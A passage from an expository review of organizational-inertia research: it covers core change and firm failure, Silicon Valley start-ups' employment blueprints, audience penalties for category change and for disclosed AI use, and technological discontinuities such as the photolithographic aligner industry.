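| Dobrev and colleagues | American carmakers, 1885–1981 | Market position, measured by engine power | Hazard model in which the effect varies with size | Up to 1.7 times the hazard; lower hazard for the smallest and largest firms |
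| Kelly and Amburgey | 136 American airlines, 1962–1985 | Products carried and other businesses owned | Hazard model with a running count of changes | No significant effect |
| Haveman (1992) | Californian savings and loan associations around deregulation | Entry into new markets | Models of performance and failure | Most types raise performance; three lower the failure hazard |
| Delacroix and Swaminathan (1991) | Californian wineries | Several types | Hazard model | No short-term harm |
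| Greve | American radio stations, 1984–1992 | Music or program format | Performance model adjusted for the chance of changing | Market share falls |
| Beck and colleagues | About 1,360 new firms around Munich, 1985–1990 | Chief executive and four others | Fixed-effects model of growth | Growth falls after a new chief executive; no clear effect of the others |

Counting the results for and against the theory would be misleading, because the studies differ so much in what they measured and how well they dealt with hidden differences between firms. The two that did the most to account for those differences, by Greve and by Beck and colleagues, both found that some changes harm performance. In Munich, the harm appeared only when the researchers compared each firm with itself. This makes it more likely that some of the studies that found no harm missed it because successful firms were the ones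 that changed. But neither study shows that the harm causes firms to fail. The evidence on failure comes from models in which change may look harmful because troubled firms changed, or safe because successful firms did.

Theorem 4's general claim that core changes raise the death rate is not well supported, but the evidence does support a weaker claim. Some deep changes temporarily disrupt an organization, which can raise its risk of failure, especially if the organization is large enough to be complicated but not rich enough to absorb the losses. Change can be the safer choice when the environment shifts suddenly and the organization can use skills it already has, as with Haveman's lenders.

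Even the highest multiplier among the carmakers, 1.7, would raise a 5% yearly risk of failure only to about 8.5%. If that increase lasted two years and the firm's new position then lowered the risk to 4%, the reduction would offset the earlier increase after about seven more years.

These studies also do not show how dangerous it is for a firm to hand its decisions to AI. Kelly and Amburgey noted in 1991 that researchers still had to test changes in goals, authority and technology. Most of the studies in the table cover products and markets, which come last in Hannan and Freeman's ranking of core features. Of the changes studied, replacing a chief executive is the nearest to a change of authority, but it usually puts a new person into an existing position, whereas a lender that lets software approve its loans changes who has the power to decide. A study of Silicon Valley start-ups that changed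 how they selected and controlled their employees comes closer to testing that kind of change.

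## What happens when a firm abandons its founders' employment model?

In 1994, Stanford researchers began following young technology firms in Silicon Valley to learn whether founders' ideas about employing people lasted, and what happened to firms that dropped them. Hannan and Freeman rank an organization's forms of authority and terms of employment as harder to change than any other core feature except its goals.

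### Imprinting

Organizations often take on features of the period in which they were founded and keep them after conditions change. Sociologists call this imprinting. The idea comes from Stinchcombe's 1965 essay, which also described the liability of newness. He did not think these features last forever. According to *Adaptation or Persistence?* (Alexy, Poetz and colleagues, 2021), he argued that an early design persists while nobody has discovered a better one, or because limited resources, vested interests or outside institutions hold it in place. The firm loses nothing by staying as it is in the first case, but in the others it may keep a design that no longer suits it.

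Imprints also vary in how long they last. For its first seven years the software company GitHub had no bosses, and its workers chose their own tasks. In 2015 it brought in managers, several layers of hierarchy and standard job titles. By contrast, when Alexy and colleagues wrote, the games company Valve had kept its two layers, the founder and everyone else, for more than two decades.

### Five ways to employ people

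The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies covered firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical and biological technology. The researchers chose firms with at least ten employees and aimed for ones no more than ten years old, so that the founders could still remember how the firm began (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001, *Labor Pains*). The typical firm was six years old at the first visit.

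The interviewers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start. They asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. Two researchers then coded each answer on three dimensions:

- attachment, meaning what keeps employees at the firm (a sense of belonging, which the researchers called love, or interesting work, or money)
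- selection, meaning what the firm looks for in recruits (skills for the task at hand, long-term potential, or cultural fit)
- control, meaning what coordinates the work (peers and a shared culture, professional norms, formal rules, or direct oversight by a boss)

These options allow 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations, but many answers fell into five of them, which the researchers called employment blueprints. The last two columns of the table, from Hannan and colleagues' *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, show how many founders held each blueprint and in how many of those founders' firms the chief executive held it too.

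| Blueprint | Attachment | Selection | Control | Founders | Chief executive agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Work | Potential | Professional norms | 13 | 6 |
| Engineering | Work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal rules | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
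| None of these | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 70 | 48 |

Of the 156 firms, 94 (60%) had the same classification both times. About 46 would have matched by chance, so founders' models tend to persist. But 48 of the 94 fitted none of the five blueprints at either time. Some of these probably moved from one unclassified combination to another, which would explain why the later statistical analysis counts 75 firms as changed instead of 62. Of the 86 firms that began with a recognizable blueprint, 46 (53%) kept it.

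Some of this persistence may be due to the founder rather than the organization. Baron and colleagues report that 64% of firms still run by a founder had changed on none of the three dimensions, compared with 24% of firms run by a later chief executive. In some of the founder-led firms, the same person may have described both models. If imprinting means that a model outlasts the person who introduced it, the evidence for it here is much weaker than the 60% figure suggests.

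### Failure and market value

Hannan and colleagues followed 154 of the firms until June 2001, and 28 of them failed. A firm counted as failed if it disbanded, disappeared without a trace, or was sold in what press reports described as a failure. The researchers who judged those reports did not know the firms' blueprints.

Firms that had changed their blueprint failed at about three times the rate of otherwise similar firms. The estimated multiplier was 3.3 (exp(1.18)) for firms without an outsider as chief executive and 3.1 (exp(1.13)) for firms that had also appointed one. Since the whole sample failed at about 4% a year, this corresponds to roughly 2% a year for unchanged firms and 6% for changed ones.

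Appointing an outsider without changing the blueprint had no appreciable effect, multiplying the hazard by 0.9. Hannan and colleagues take this as support for their prediction that a new blueprint is more destabilizing than a new leader. However, only 18 firms had appointed an outsider and kept their blueprint, and the estimate is compatible with a hazard anywhere from roughly a sixth of normal to five times normal. The study therefore can't rule out that appointing an outsider is just as dangerous as changing the blueprint.

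Changing the blueprint had no clear effect on a firm's chance of going public, which 42 firms did after the researchers first visited them. It did affect their value afterwards. With y for a firm's market value at the end of a month, and C equal to 1 if it had changed its blueprint without appointing an outsider, the estimated model is

ln yₜ = 0.98 ln yₜ₋₁ − 0.05C + other terms

Market value therefore grew about 5% a month more slowly after a change. Hannan and colleagues compound this over three years and conclude that an unchanged firm would be worth 5.8 times as much as a changed one, and Rigoglioso (2007), in a summary for Stanford's business school, repeats the figure as nearly six. But that calculation treats the 0.98 as if it were 1. With 0.98, part of each month's loss fades, and the gap in ln y after 36 months is

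0.05 × (1 − 0.98³⁶) / 0.02 ≈ 1.29

which makes the unchanged firm worth about 3.6 times as much. This is still a very large difference, though it comes from only 42 firms.

The loss was smaller, about 3% a month, when an outsider had also taken over. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the leaders who made the original understanding are the ones who break it.

No firm founded on the commitment blueprint failed, not even those that later abandoned it. This has attracted attention because many people in Silicon Valley thought the model was unworkable there. But there were only about eleven such firms. About 20% of the other firms failed, and at that rate there would still be a 9% chance that all eleven survived.

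### Who leaves after a change

The 1984 theory leaves open exactly how a change disrupts an organization. Baron and colleagues looked at one possible mechanism, which is that employees quit. They had yearly turnover figures for 101 of the firms, mostly covering 1991 to 1994. Because a few firms had extremely high turnover, they analyzed its square root. With n for the number of dimensions on which the founder's and chief executive's blueprints differed, their simplest model is

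√turnover = 2.594 + 0.66n

Baron and colleagues report a difference of 3.9 percentage points between a complete change and no change. They calculated it by squaring 3 × 0.66, which is the difference between the square roots of the two predicted rates. Squaring each prediction before subtracting gives about 7% a year for a firm with no change (n = 0) and 21% for a firm with a complete change (n = 3). The gap is about 14 points, so their model implies a much bigger effect than they reported.

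Long-serving employees seem to have been the most likely to leave. For each dimension of the employment model that had changed, the share of employees with at least five years at the firm was 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was 5.1 points higher, after controlling for recent turnover. Baron and colleagues had considered the opposite possibility, that newcomers would join because of the firm's old reputation and quickly leave. The tenure figures count against that, but they cover only employees who were still at the firm.

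Hiring a new chief executive was also associated with higher turnover, but most of that association disappeared once the researchers controlled for changes in the employment blueprint. Employees apparently left more because of the new terms of work than because of the new chief executive.

Higher turnover was in turn associated with slower revenue growth in the 54 firms with complete data. The estimates imply that a firm that would otherwise reach $15.9 million in revenue would reach only about $12.9 million if its turnover were ten points higher. The blueprint change itself had no clear effect on revenue once the analysis accounted for turnover.

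The Stanford studies linked new blueprints to departures and to failure, and departures to slower growth. They did not test whether the departures explain the failures. A firm could also fail after a change because its remaining employees cooperated less or its leaders spent too much time on the reorganization.

Turnover was particularly high in firms that left the star or commitment blueprint for an unclassified combination, meaning one outside the five blueprints. It also tended to be higher in firms that moved from engineering or an unclassified combination to bureaucracy. Baron and colleagues report that turnover fell after a move from bureaucracy to engineering and was very high after a move from star to bureaucracy, but each of those results comes from a single firm.

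### How far can the results be trusted?

The failure analysis estimates 22 coefficients from 28 failures, far too few for precise results. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier of 3.3 runs from about 1.2 to 9. With so few failures, only a large estimate would be statistically significant, so the true effect is probably smaller.

The recorded blueprints could be wrong, since founders were recalling what they had thought years before. Hannan and colleagues reply that the founders' recollections predicted how much administration a firm had at the time of the interview, while the chief executives' current blueprints did not. If founders had rewritten the past to match the present, the chief executives' answers should have predicted it better. Some founders also called their original ideas naive. This defense is reasonable, but the coding added other errors. When an answer was unclear,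 the researchers chose skills, interesting work and peer control, which together make up the engineering blueprint. A firm could therefore appear to have changed its blueprint because its founder's answer was vague and its chief executive's was clear. Random errors of this kind would usually make the effect of change look smaller than it is.

Hannan and colleagues knew only whether each firm had changed its employment model by the time of its interview, not when. They counted only failures after the interview, so the failures cannot have caused the changes. But they could not tell whether the risk of failure was highest just after a change and then fell, as the reset-clock idea implies. The data also leave out firms that changed and failed before the interviews, and treat any firm that changed afterwards as unchanged. Both problems would tend to make change look less dangerous than it was.

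The more serious concern is that trouble may have caused both the change and the failure. Hannan and colleagues searched for factors that predicted a change of blueprint and found none beyond industry, revenue and age, which they had already controlled for. In the earlier study, the link between changing blueprint and turnover was no weaker after controlling for layoffs and financial or legal turmoil. Hannan and colleagues also point out that firms that had changed blueprint were worth no less than others on their first day of trading. They argue that investors should have noticed by then if the change had been a sign of hidden weakness.

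Investors might equally have discovered the weakness over the following months, which would produce the same slow decline in value. Hannan told Rigoglioso that firms often change how they manage employees to cut costs, and interviews suggested that investors sometimes pressed for tighter control when money was short. A shortage of money can cause a firm to fail under any blueprint, and the study's revenue data would not fully capture that shortage.

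All the firms were in one region during a technology boom, when skilled employees were so scarce that anyone who disliked a new employment model could easily find another job. More people would probably have stayed in a region with fewer vacancies. Hannan and colleagues found broadly the same pattern after the market turned down in 2000, but their records stop in mid-2001.

Unlike most of the research on newspapers, carmakers and airlines, the study can partly separate the process effect from the content effect. The results were much the same whether the researchers controlled for the blueprint a firm started with or the one it ended up with. They also looked for particular changes that improved performance and found no robust examples, except that firms that gave up the star blueprint seemed to have an advantage in going public. So the harm seems to come from changing itself, although with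 a sample of this size the researchers could easily have missed a new blueprint that helped a few firms.

### Principles last longer than practices

Nobody seems to have repeated the Stanford study on a new set of firms, so later research on imprinting can only test parts of it. Alexy and colleagues followed how eight young European ventures divided tasks, shared information and rewarded people. They criticize earlier studies for comparing a firm's beginning with a single later date, because this misses times when founders could have changed the design and chose not to.

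The ventures often changed their actual arrangements, usually in small steps and without much planning, but the founders' general principles of organizing changed much less. Some founders kept a principle for almost ideological reasons, even when their experience suggested it didn't work. Others interpreted a principle more broadly so that it covered a new arrangement. Founders replaced their principles in only two cases, and both times they adopted ideas that other members already held.

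This helps explain how firms that reorganize constantly can still carry an imprint. The Stanford interviewers asked about premises, so a firm could have rewritten its procedures every year and still counted as unchanged. Eight ventures are too few to show how common this is. An imprint may also depend on people other than the founders. *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, by De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, examines how the remaining members of a social venture shaped the founders' imprint after the founders left early.

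### What the blueprints measure about control

Autocracy is the only one of the five blueprints that relies on a boss who directly oversees people's work. The other four rely on peers, professional norms or formal rules. Firms founded on autocracy had an estimated failure hazard 2.3 times that of engineering firms, but there were only five autocratic firms and the difference could be due to chance. The study gives no reason to think that closer supervision helps a firm survive.

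It also does not show what happens when a firm gives up human control, because people did the work and made the decisions under every blueprint. The interviewers did not ask who could stop a firm's actions or who was accountable for them.

The results are more useful as a warning about the transition. Suppose a firm with the engineering blueprint hired programmers who came for difficult technical work, and now asks them to check what AI systems produce. Their reason for staying has changed, and the firm will probably look for different skills and coordinate the work differently too. Experienced employees may leave just when the firm needs people who can tell whether the systems are working properly. If the firm also cuts its staff, it has fewer people left to lose, but each departure takes away a larger share of what the remaining employees know.

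### Start-ups founded around AI

A firm founded around AI avoids this transition. Kim and Koning's working paper *AI-Native Firms* compares such firms with other American start-ups of the same industry and age. The sample includes firms from the start-up program Y Combinator and others that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024. The AI-native firms are 25% smaller. Engineers make up a 13% larger share of their staff, while the shares of managers and of entry-level workers are each about 15% smaller. Their hierarchies are flatter by half a seniority level, yet investors value them about as highly as the other start-ups.

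Giving employees AI tools does not seem to produce this structure. According to a blog post about the research, *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*, a firm's use of such tools, judged by its job advertisements, barely predicts its size or hierarchy. Whether the firm builds AI into the product it sells does predict them. Such products may need fewer people to deliver, or founders who choose them may also prefer small teams.

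Founders describe small size as a deliberate choice. The Star's *Built to stay small* (2025) reports that the start-up Sailplane had six people and planned to end the year with no more than ten. The head of another, Lex, spent about 70% of his time on engineering and expected to lose that freedom if the firm hired many more people. In *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, Walker (2026) uses data from Carta, a company that serves start-ups, and finds that AI-native firms are increasing their revenue at record speed with fewer employees. These firms still spend as much as before or more, because payments for AI use replace wages.

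These figures show how many people work at a firm and at what level, but not who makes the decisions. A firm with ten employees and no middle managers might have a founder who checks everything important, or might let AI systems deal with customers and money unsupervised. Valuations are also a poor measure of survival, and most of these firms are too young for anyone to know how long they will last.

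Staying small may spare firms a problem that Hannan described to Rigoglioso. As start-ups grow, bureaucracy and autocracy work better, but switching to them from a star or commitment blueprint is dangerous. A firm that can increase its sales without hiring may never have to switch. But if imprinting works as the Stanford researchers think, the firm will also tend to keep whatever arrangements for human control its founders chose. If the founders left people out of its decisions, and customers or regulators later insist that someone be responsible, the firm will have to make a core change to comply.

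## Do audiences punish organizations that change category?

Hannan and colleagues point out that research on inertia has concentrated on disruption inside organizations. It has paid less attention to a second danger, that a core change violates what customers, employees and other supporters take for granted. A vegetarian restaurant that could become a steakhouse overnight, with skilled cooks and reliable suppliers, would avoid the disruption of a long reorganization but might still lose most of its customers.

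### Identity as an assumption

Pólos, Hannan and Carroll built a formal theory of these expectations in *Foundations of a Theory of Social Forms* (2000; final version 2002). They locate an organization's identity in social codes, which are rules about the features it may have. Identity can't consist of a fixed list of features, because organizations change constantly and people still recognize them.

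An audience holds a code as a default if it assumes that the organization satisfies the code unless it sees evidence to the contrary. Diners at a vegetarian restaurant don't test the soup for beef stock. In symbols, for a code σ,

D(σ) and not V(σ) → S(σ)

where D means that σ is a default, V that the audience perceives a violation, and S that the audience treats σ as satisfied. Society enforces the code if a perceived violation makes the audience's valuation of the organization drop suddenly.

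Audiences therefore don't punish a violation until somebody discovers it. They do punish an organization that leaves one code for another, even if both are respectable. A restaurant that becomes a steakhouse may meet every expectation of a steakhouse from its first evening, but it has still broken the code that its regular customers applied to it.

This gives inertia a cause outside the organization. Even if an organization's members are willing and able to change it, it may stay as it is because its supporters would leave if it changed. Hsu and Hannan (2005), in *Identities, Genres, and Organizational Forms*, expect audiences to punish change most when they all hold the same code. They also expect a generalist to have more freedom to change than a specialist. The consulting firm Accenture, which advises on many subjects, would risk less by entering a new field than Mercer, which they describe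 as focused on human resources.

Explanations based on expectations can be circular, and this theory is especially prone to that problem because Pólos and colleagues detect a code by the drop in valuation after an organization violates it.

### Belonging to two categories, or moving between them

A restaurant that serves both sushi and pizza belongs to two categories at once, which researchers call category spanning. A vegetarian restaurant that becomes a steakhouse moves from one category to another. Inertia theory is about moving, but most of the evidence is about spanning, and a penalty for one doesn't imply a penalty for the other. Serving both sushi and pizza may confuse new customers, even if the restaurant has never let its regulars down. The steakhouse has let its old customers down, although new ones can easily understand what it serves.

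Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2007), in *Logics of organization theory*, extended the theory to membership in several categories. Membership can be partial, so a comic Western belongs to the Western genre to some degree. Hsu, Hannan and Koçak (2009), in *Multiple Category Memberships in Markets*, used this idea to explain why spanning categories should reduce an offering's appeal. An offering attracts an audience if it fits the audience's idea of the category and its producer has put effort into reaching that audience. A film that looks more like a Western looks less like other genres, and its producer has a fixed amount of effort to divide among audiences.

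Suppose every seller works 40 hours a week. A seller who divides that time equally between coins and dolls spends 20 hours on each, but competes with specialists who spend all 40 on one. The generalist is the weaker competitor in both markets. This reasoning fails if a large generalist has more resources than the specialists, or if nobody specializes in one of the categories.

### Stock analysts

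The best-known evidence on spanning categories is Ezra Zuckerman's *The Categorical Imperative* (1999), a study of American firms from 1985 to 1994. Securities analysts specialize by industry, and Zuckerman reported that a firm's shares traded at a discount when the analysts who followed its industries did not cover it. He argued that analysts struggle to make sense of a firm whose mix of businesses does not match their categories, and that investors then give it less attention.

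Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, could not reproduce two of Zuckerman's three sets of results. Using data that Zuckerman shared with them, they traced the discrepancy to a coding error in the original study and to differences between sources of analyst data. They also tried many other plausible analyses and a later period, and found that the results were not robust. Audience theorists have relied heavily on Zuckerman's study, so the case for a spanning penalty now depends much more on evidence from other markets.

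### Films and online auctions

Hsu and colleagues studied 398 films that opened in American theaters in 2002 and 2003. Three film websites sorted them into 17 genres. If all three listed a film as a Western and one also listed it as a comedy, its grades of membership were 1 and 1/3, or shares of 0.75 and 0.25. With pᵢ for the share of genre i, the width of the film's position is

1 − Σpᵢ²

which comes to 0.375 for this film. A film with one genre scores 0, and one with three equally strong genres scores about 0.67.

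Hsu and colleagues controlled for budget, stars, the number of opening theaters and the popularity of each genre, among other factors. Their estimates imply that a film with three equally strong genres scored about 0.6 points lower with ordinary users, on a ten-point scale, and earned about 75% less at the box office than an otherwise similar film with one genre. The box office estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 88%, and it drops to 42% without the controls for individual genres.

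The websites' genre lists record how outsiders saw each film, which avoids the circularity in the theory. But poor quality may make a film hard to classify, and so cause both the long list of genres and the low ratings.

The second half of the study covers 1,444 eBay auctions that ended on August 31, 2001, in 23 categories such as dolls, watches and Elvis memorabilia. Sellers who listed items in more than one category that day had 44% lower odds of selling an item. Sellers who had sold in more than one category over the previous 17 months had 41% lower odds. If a specialist had a 50% chance of a sale, a similar seller who had done both would have about a 25% chance. These estimates account for the seller's reputation and number of auctions.

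Sellers who were generalists at the time also wrote less informative titles, which less often included the abbreviations and quality grades that collectors look for. This fits the idea of divided effort. Past generalists wrote titles of normal quality on average but still sold less, so Hsu and colleagues looked for a cause among buyers. They measured the strength of each category's shared identity by the proportion of bidders with usernames such as "elvis\*fan" or "trainman1". A generalist past made no difference to the odds of a sale in categories where no bidders had such names, but it cut the odds by about 72% where 20% of bidders did, the highest proportion in the data.

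Hsu and colleagues conclude that committed collectors punished these sellers for who they were rather than for a lack of skill. The penalty remained after the study controlled for the seller's experience and number of repeat buyers in the category. But skill may still explain part of the penalty, because in the categories with the strongest identities, past generalists were less likely than past specialists to use the right abbreviations. The abbreviations had no clear effect on sales, but failing to use them may be a sign of other weaknesses that the study did not measure, such as poor descriptions.

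### Worse work, or the same work judged more harshly?

Spanning categories could hurt a producer because divided effort makes the work worse, because the audience is confused about what is being offered, or because the audience doubts the producer's commitment. Sales figures alone can't show which of these explanations is right.

Wine critics sometimes taste without knowing who made the wine, which helps separate a wine's quality from how critics perceive its producer. Negro and Leung (2013), in *"Actual" and Perceptual Effects of Category Spanning*, compared blind and non-blind ratings of the same wines. Among wines with equal blind ratings, those from wineries that worked in more than one style received lower ratings when critics knew the producer. Since the blind ratings were equal, a loss of quality from dividing effort between styles can't explain the gap. But critics who know the producer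 also know its reputation and prices, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with categories.

In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Leung and Sharkey (2014) used a natural experiment on a website where individuals lend money to one another. They matched similar cases across two groups and compared how outcomes changed over time in each (difference-in-differences). Like a fixed-effects model, this method removes constant differences in quality. They found that spanning categories could lower a borrower's appeal even when quality did not differ.

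Both studies support the claim that the audience's perceptions produce a real penalty. Neither shows whether the cause is confusion or doubt about commitment. A clear explanation of the offering should remove confusion, but it may not remove doubt about commitment, because explaining that a winery makes two styles also confirms that it hasn't committed to either.

### When mixing categories does no harm

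Martin Ruef and Kelly Patterson's *Credit and Classification* (2009) shows that the penalty grew as the system for classifying industries became settled. They studied the credit ratings that R. G. Dun and Company gave to American businesses between 1870 and 1900, while the company was still developing one of the country's first general systems of this kind. At first, belonging to several industries did little harm unless the combination was rare or made up of ambiguous parts. Later, credit reporters paid more attention to firms that crossed the system's boundaries and penalized them more.

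A market can be large without having settled categories. In 1998, 130 producers sold over $12.6 billion of disk arrays, which are storage systems that link several hard disks. Yet *In the Bud?* (McKendrick, Jaffee and colleagues, 2000) found that the producers did not agree on a name for their kind of company, and that stock analysts preferred the broader label "data storage". In the theory's terms, a disk array producer had no code to violate. McKendrick and colleagues argue that codes form faster when many firms start up to make one product, because outsiders can then see what those firms have in common.

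Audiences also differ in what they want. Elizabeth Pontikes, in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2012), studied software firms from 1990 to 2002. Firms that used ambiguous labels for their markets appealed less to customers but more to venture capitalists. Customers want to know what a product does, while venture capitalists hope to find the next market before it has a clear name. The same vagueness can help a young firm raise money and later make its product harder to sell.

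Experience can reverse the penalty within a single audience. Reschke and Leung (2021) found in *Variety is the Spice of Life* that new lenders on the lending site Prosper marked down borrowers who didn't fit the usual types, while lenders who had made many evaluations favored those borrowers as a way to spread their risks.

More recent evidence from the labor market even suggests a penalty for specialists. In *The Cost of Specialist Signaling*, Jang, Benson and Leung (2025) used an unannounced redesign that hid workers' degree of specialization from employers during initial screening on an online platform. While employers could see it, self-described specialists got 33% more profile views than self-described generalists. But those views were 70% less likely to lead to an interview offer, so specialists received 59% fewer offers. A clear identity attracted employers' attention, but many apparently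 concluded from it that the worker did not suit their particular job.

These results show that audiences do not always punish organizations that span categories. The penalty is most likely where categories are well established and the audience uses them to decide what to buy, as committed collectors do.

### Do audiences punish the move itself?

The evidence that audiences punish organizations for changing category is weaker. Greve found that American radio stations lost market share after changing format, but a country music fan who stops listening when a station switches to rock may simply dislike rock. To isolate a penalty for changing, a researcher would have to test whether rock fans rate the converted station lower than one that has always played the same songs.

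The eBay results come closer to testing a change of category, because they include sellers who had worked in several categories but listed in only one on the day studied. Some of these sellers may have moved from dolls to coins, and buyers could see their histories. Others may have sold both all along and listed only coins that day, so the estimate combines the effect of changing category with the effect of working in several at once.

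Giacomo Negro, Michael Hannan and Hayagreeva Rao studied actual moves in *Category Reinterpretation and Defection* (2011). Traditional makers of Barolo and Barbaresco, two red wines from northwestern Italy, aged their wine in large old casks. Modernists adopted small French oak barrels, which changed the taste. Traditionalists saw this as defection, but the modernists kept selling their wine under the same names and offered a new interpretation of what those names meant. The case shows that categories don't always stay fixed when firms move. If enough respected producers make the same move, they may change the category's code, and the audience may stop regarding the move as a violation.

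In *Technology, Identity, and Inertia* (2009), Mary Tripsas followed a firm that its members and outsiders knew as a digital photography company. She found that this identity filtered what members noticed, so they could miss technologies unrelated to photography. The identity was also hard to change deliberately because it had become part of the firm's routines and outsiders' beliefs. The study explains well how expectations outside a firm can reinforce habits inside it. As a single case, it can't show how much the change hurt the firm or how often such changes fail.

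The size of the move probably matters too. Leung (2014), in *Dilettante or Renaissance Person?*, examined the job histories of freelancers on the website Elance. Employers preferred freelancers who had moved gradually between similar jobs over both those who had never moved and those who had jumped between very different jobs. Leung interprets the order of jobs as a sign of commitment. Moving from writing advertisements to writing speeches appears to build on a skill, while moving from advertisements to accounting and then to web design appears aimless. If audiences judge firms the same way, a firm could reduce the penalty by moving in small steps, each related to the last.

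An audience penalty for changing category is a reasonable inference from the theory and from studies of organizations that span categories, but there is little direct proof of it. The most direct evidence is that employees left Silicon Valley firms at a higher rate after the firms changed their employment model.

### When customers learn that AI did the work

People who hire a translator or a designer have usually taken for granted that a person does the work. If clients hold this as a default, a firm that gives the work to AI violates it once they find out, even if the quality stays the same.

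Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong, Zheng Fang and Zhe Qu tested whether customers buy less when they know the seller is a chatbot in a field experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019). They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a person or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Since the same system made both kinds of call, better technology alone would not necessarily remove the penalty.

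Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) reports thirteen experiments on people and firms that disclosed their use of AI, including professors who used it for grading and designers who used it for clients. Disclosure consistently lowered trust. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of legitimacy, much as an audience theorist would. They argue that people see using AI as a departure from the proper way to do the job. Trust still fell, but less, among people with favorable attitudes to technology. It fell more when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it.

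These findings give firms a reason to keep quiet. Let d be the loss from disclosing AI use, e the larger loss from exposure, and q the chance of exposure. Concealment costs less on average as long as

qe < d

If exposure does 1.5 times as much damage as disclosure, a firm that cares only about these losses will conceal its use of AI unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. If the market penalty for using AI is low, it may therefore be low only because customers don't know about the AI.

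For creative writing, the penalty seems modest but persistent. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports sixteen experiments that Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran in 2023 and 2024 with about 27,000 participants. People rated the same text about 6% lower on average when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it. The penalty appeared across different kinds of writing and descriptions of the AI's role. A lower rating in an experiment does not translate directly into lost sales, because participants usually don't pay for the text and can't choose a cheaper version.

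It is harder to say whether the penalty is shrinking. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, gives one reason to expect that it will shrink. In four experiments, people judged colleagues who used AI to be lazier and less competent than those who used other tools or help. But in a hiring task, managers who often used AI themselves did not share this bias. If experience with AI explains the difference, the penalty should fall as more people use it. Alternatively, people who already liked AI may have been the first to adopt it, in which case wider use would change less. Researchers could settle this by repeating one experiment every year with the same wording and comparable samples.

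The theory predicts that the penalty will fade where customers stop assuming that a person did the work. How soon that happens may depend on the category. Customers of a new kind of online service may have no settled expectations about who does the work. But Hsu and Hannan argue that audiences apply a category's defaults to every organization they accept as a member. Clients who regard a company as a law firm will therefore assume that a lawyer has read their contract, and the firm can violate that code even if it has used AI since its founding.

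## When does new technology destroy established firms?

A firm can lose even customers who trust it if a new technology lets rivals do the same work much better or more cheaply. The routines that made the firm reliable then keep it producing something few people want. But established firms survive many technological upheavals, and researchers have tried to work out why some ruin them and others don't.

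### When old skills lose their value

In an influential 1986 study of cement producers, airlines and minicomputer makers over a combined 165 years, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson identified eight technological discontinuities. These are advances so large that no improvement in the older technology could keep it competitive. A discontinuity is competence-enhancing if it builds on what firms in the industry already know, and competence-destroying if it requires new skills.

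In the 1890s, American cement producers began replacing vertical kilns, which they loaded in batches, with rotary kilns that ran continuously. Skill in running a vertical kiln lost most of its value. By contrast, an airline that bought its first jets could fly them on its existing routes and sell tickets through its existing offices.

Tushman and Anderson expected competence-destroying change to bring in new firms and drive out old ones, and competence-enhancing change to strengthen the leading firms. According to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a summary of their article, the data supported their main hypotheses, but airlines had no competence-destroying change. Their evidence that such change harms established firms therefore comes from only the other two industries they studied. The finding may also be circular, because a researcher who already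 knows which firms failed may be more inclined to call the technology competence-destroying.

The same technology can affect two industries differently. Jets suited the airlines, but established aircraft makers misjudged them. Henderson and Clark (1990) explain in *Architectural Innovation* that these firms knew they would need expertise in jet engines but did not foresee how differently these engines would interact with the rest of the plane. This oversight helped Boeing become the industry's leader.

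### Firms that know every component

A product has components, such as the blade and motor of a room fan, and an architecture, the way they work together. Henderson and Clark call an innovation architectural if it changes the links between components but not the basic idea behind each one. A maker of large ceiling fans already understands motors and blades when portable fans appear. But a portable fan's motor sits in the room next to a much smaller blade, so the motor's size and the weight of the housing matter in new ways.

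Firms easily overlook their architectural knowledge because it becomes part of how they are organized. The fan maker's motor and blade designers meet every week because their parts affect each other. The control designers ask about the motor's power but ignore its materials, which have never mattered to them. These habits save time while the architecture stays the same, but after it changes, the designers may discuss the wrong things when they meet.

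Henderson and Clark studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They gathered cost and sales data for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The machines went through four architectural changes, and a new entrant took the lead each time. The table shows firms' shares of each generation's total sales up to 1986.

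| Generation | Leader | Share of the previous generation's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In a contact aligner, the mask that carries the pattern touches the wafer and can damage it. A proximity aligner leaves a small gap between them, so the mechanism that sets the gap must be very accurate. Kasper's proximity aligner used a slightly modified version of its old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed their processing, which had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners. Its engineers then examined Canon's better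 machine, judged it by their usual criteria, and dismissed it as a copy. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

GCA also dismissed Nikon's machine as a copy at first, but it kept struggling after it understood the threat. Nikon had improved how the components interacted, while GCA's engineers worked in departments organized by component, and few were responsible for those interactions. *The fog of change* describes the same problem inside organizations, where leaders cannot see which units depend on one another.

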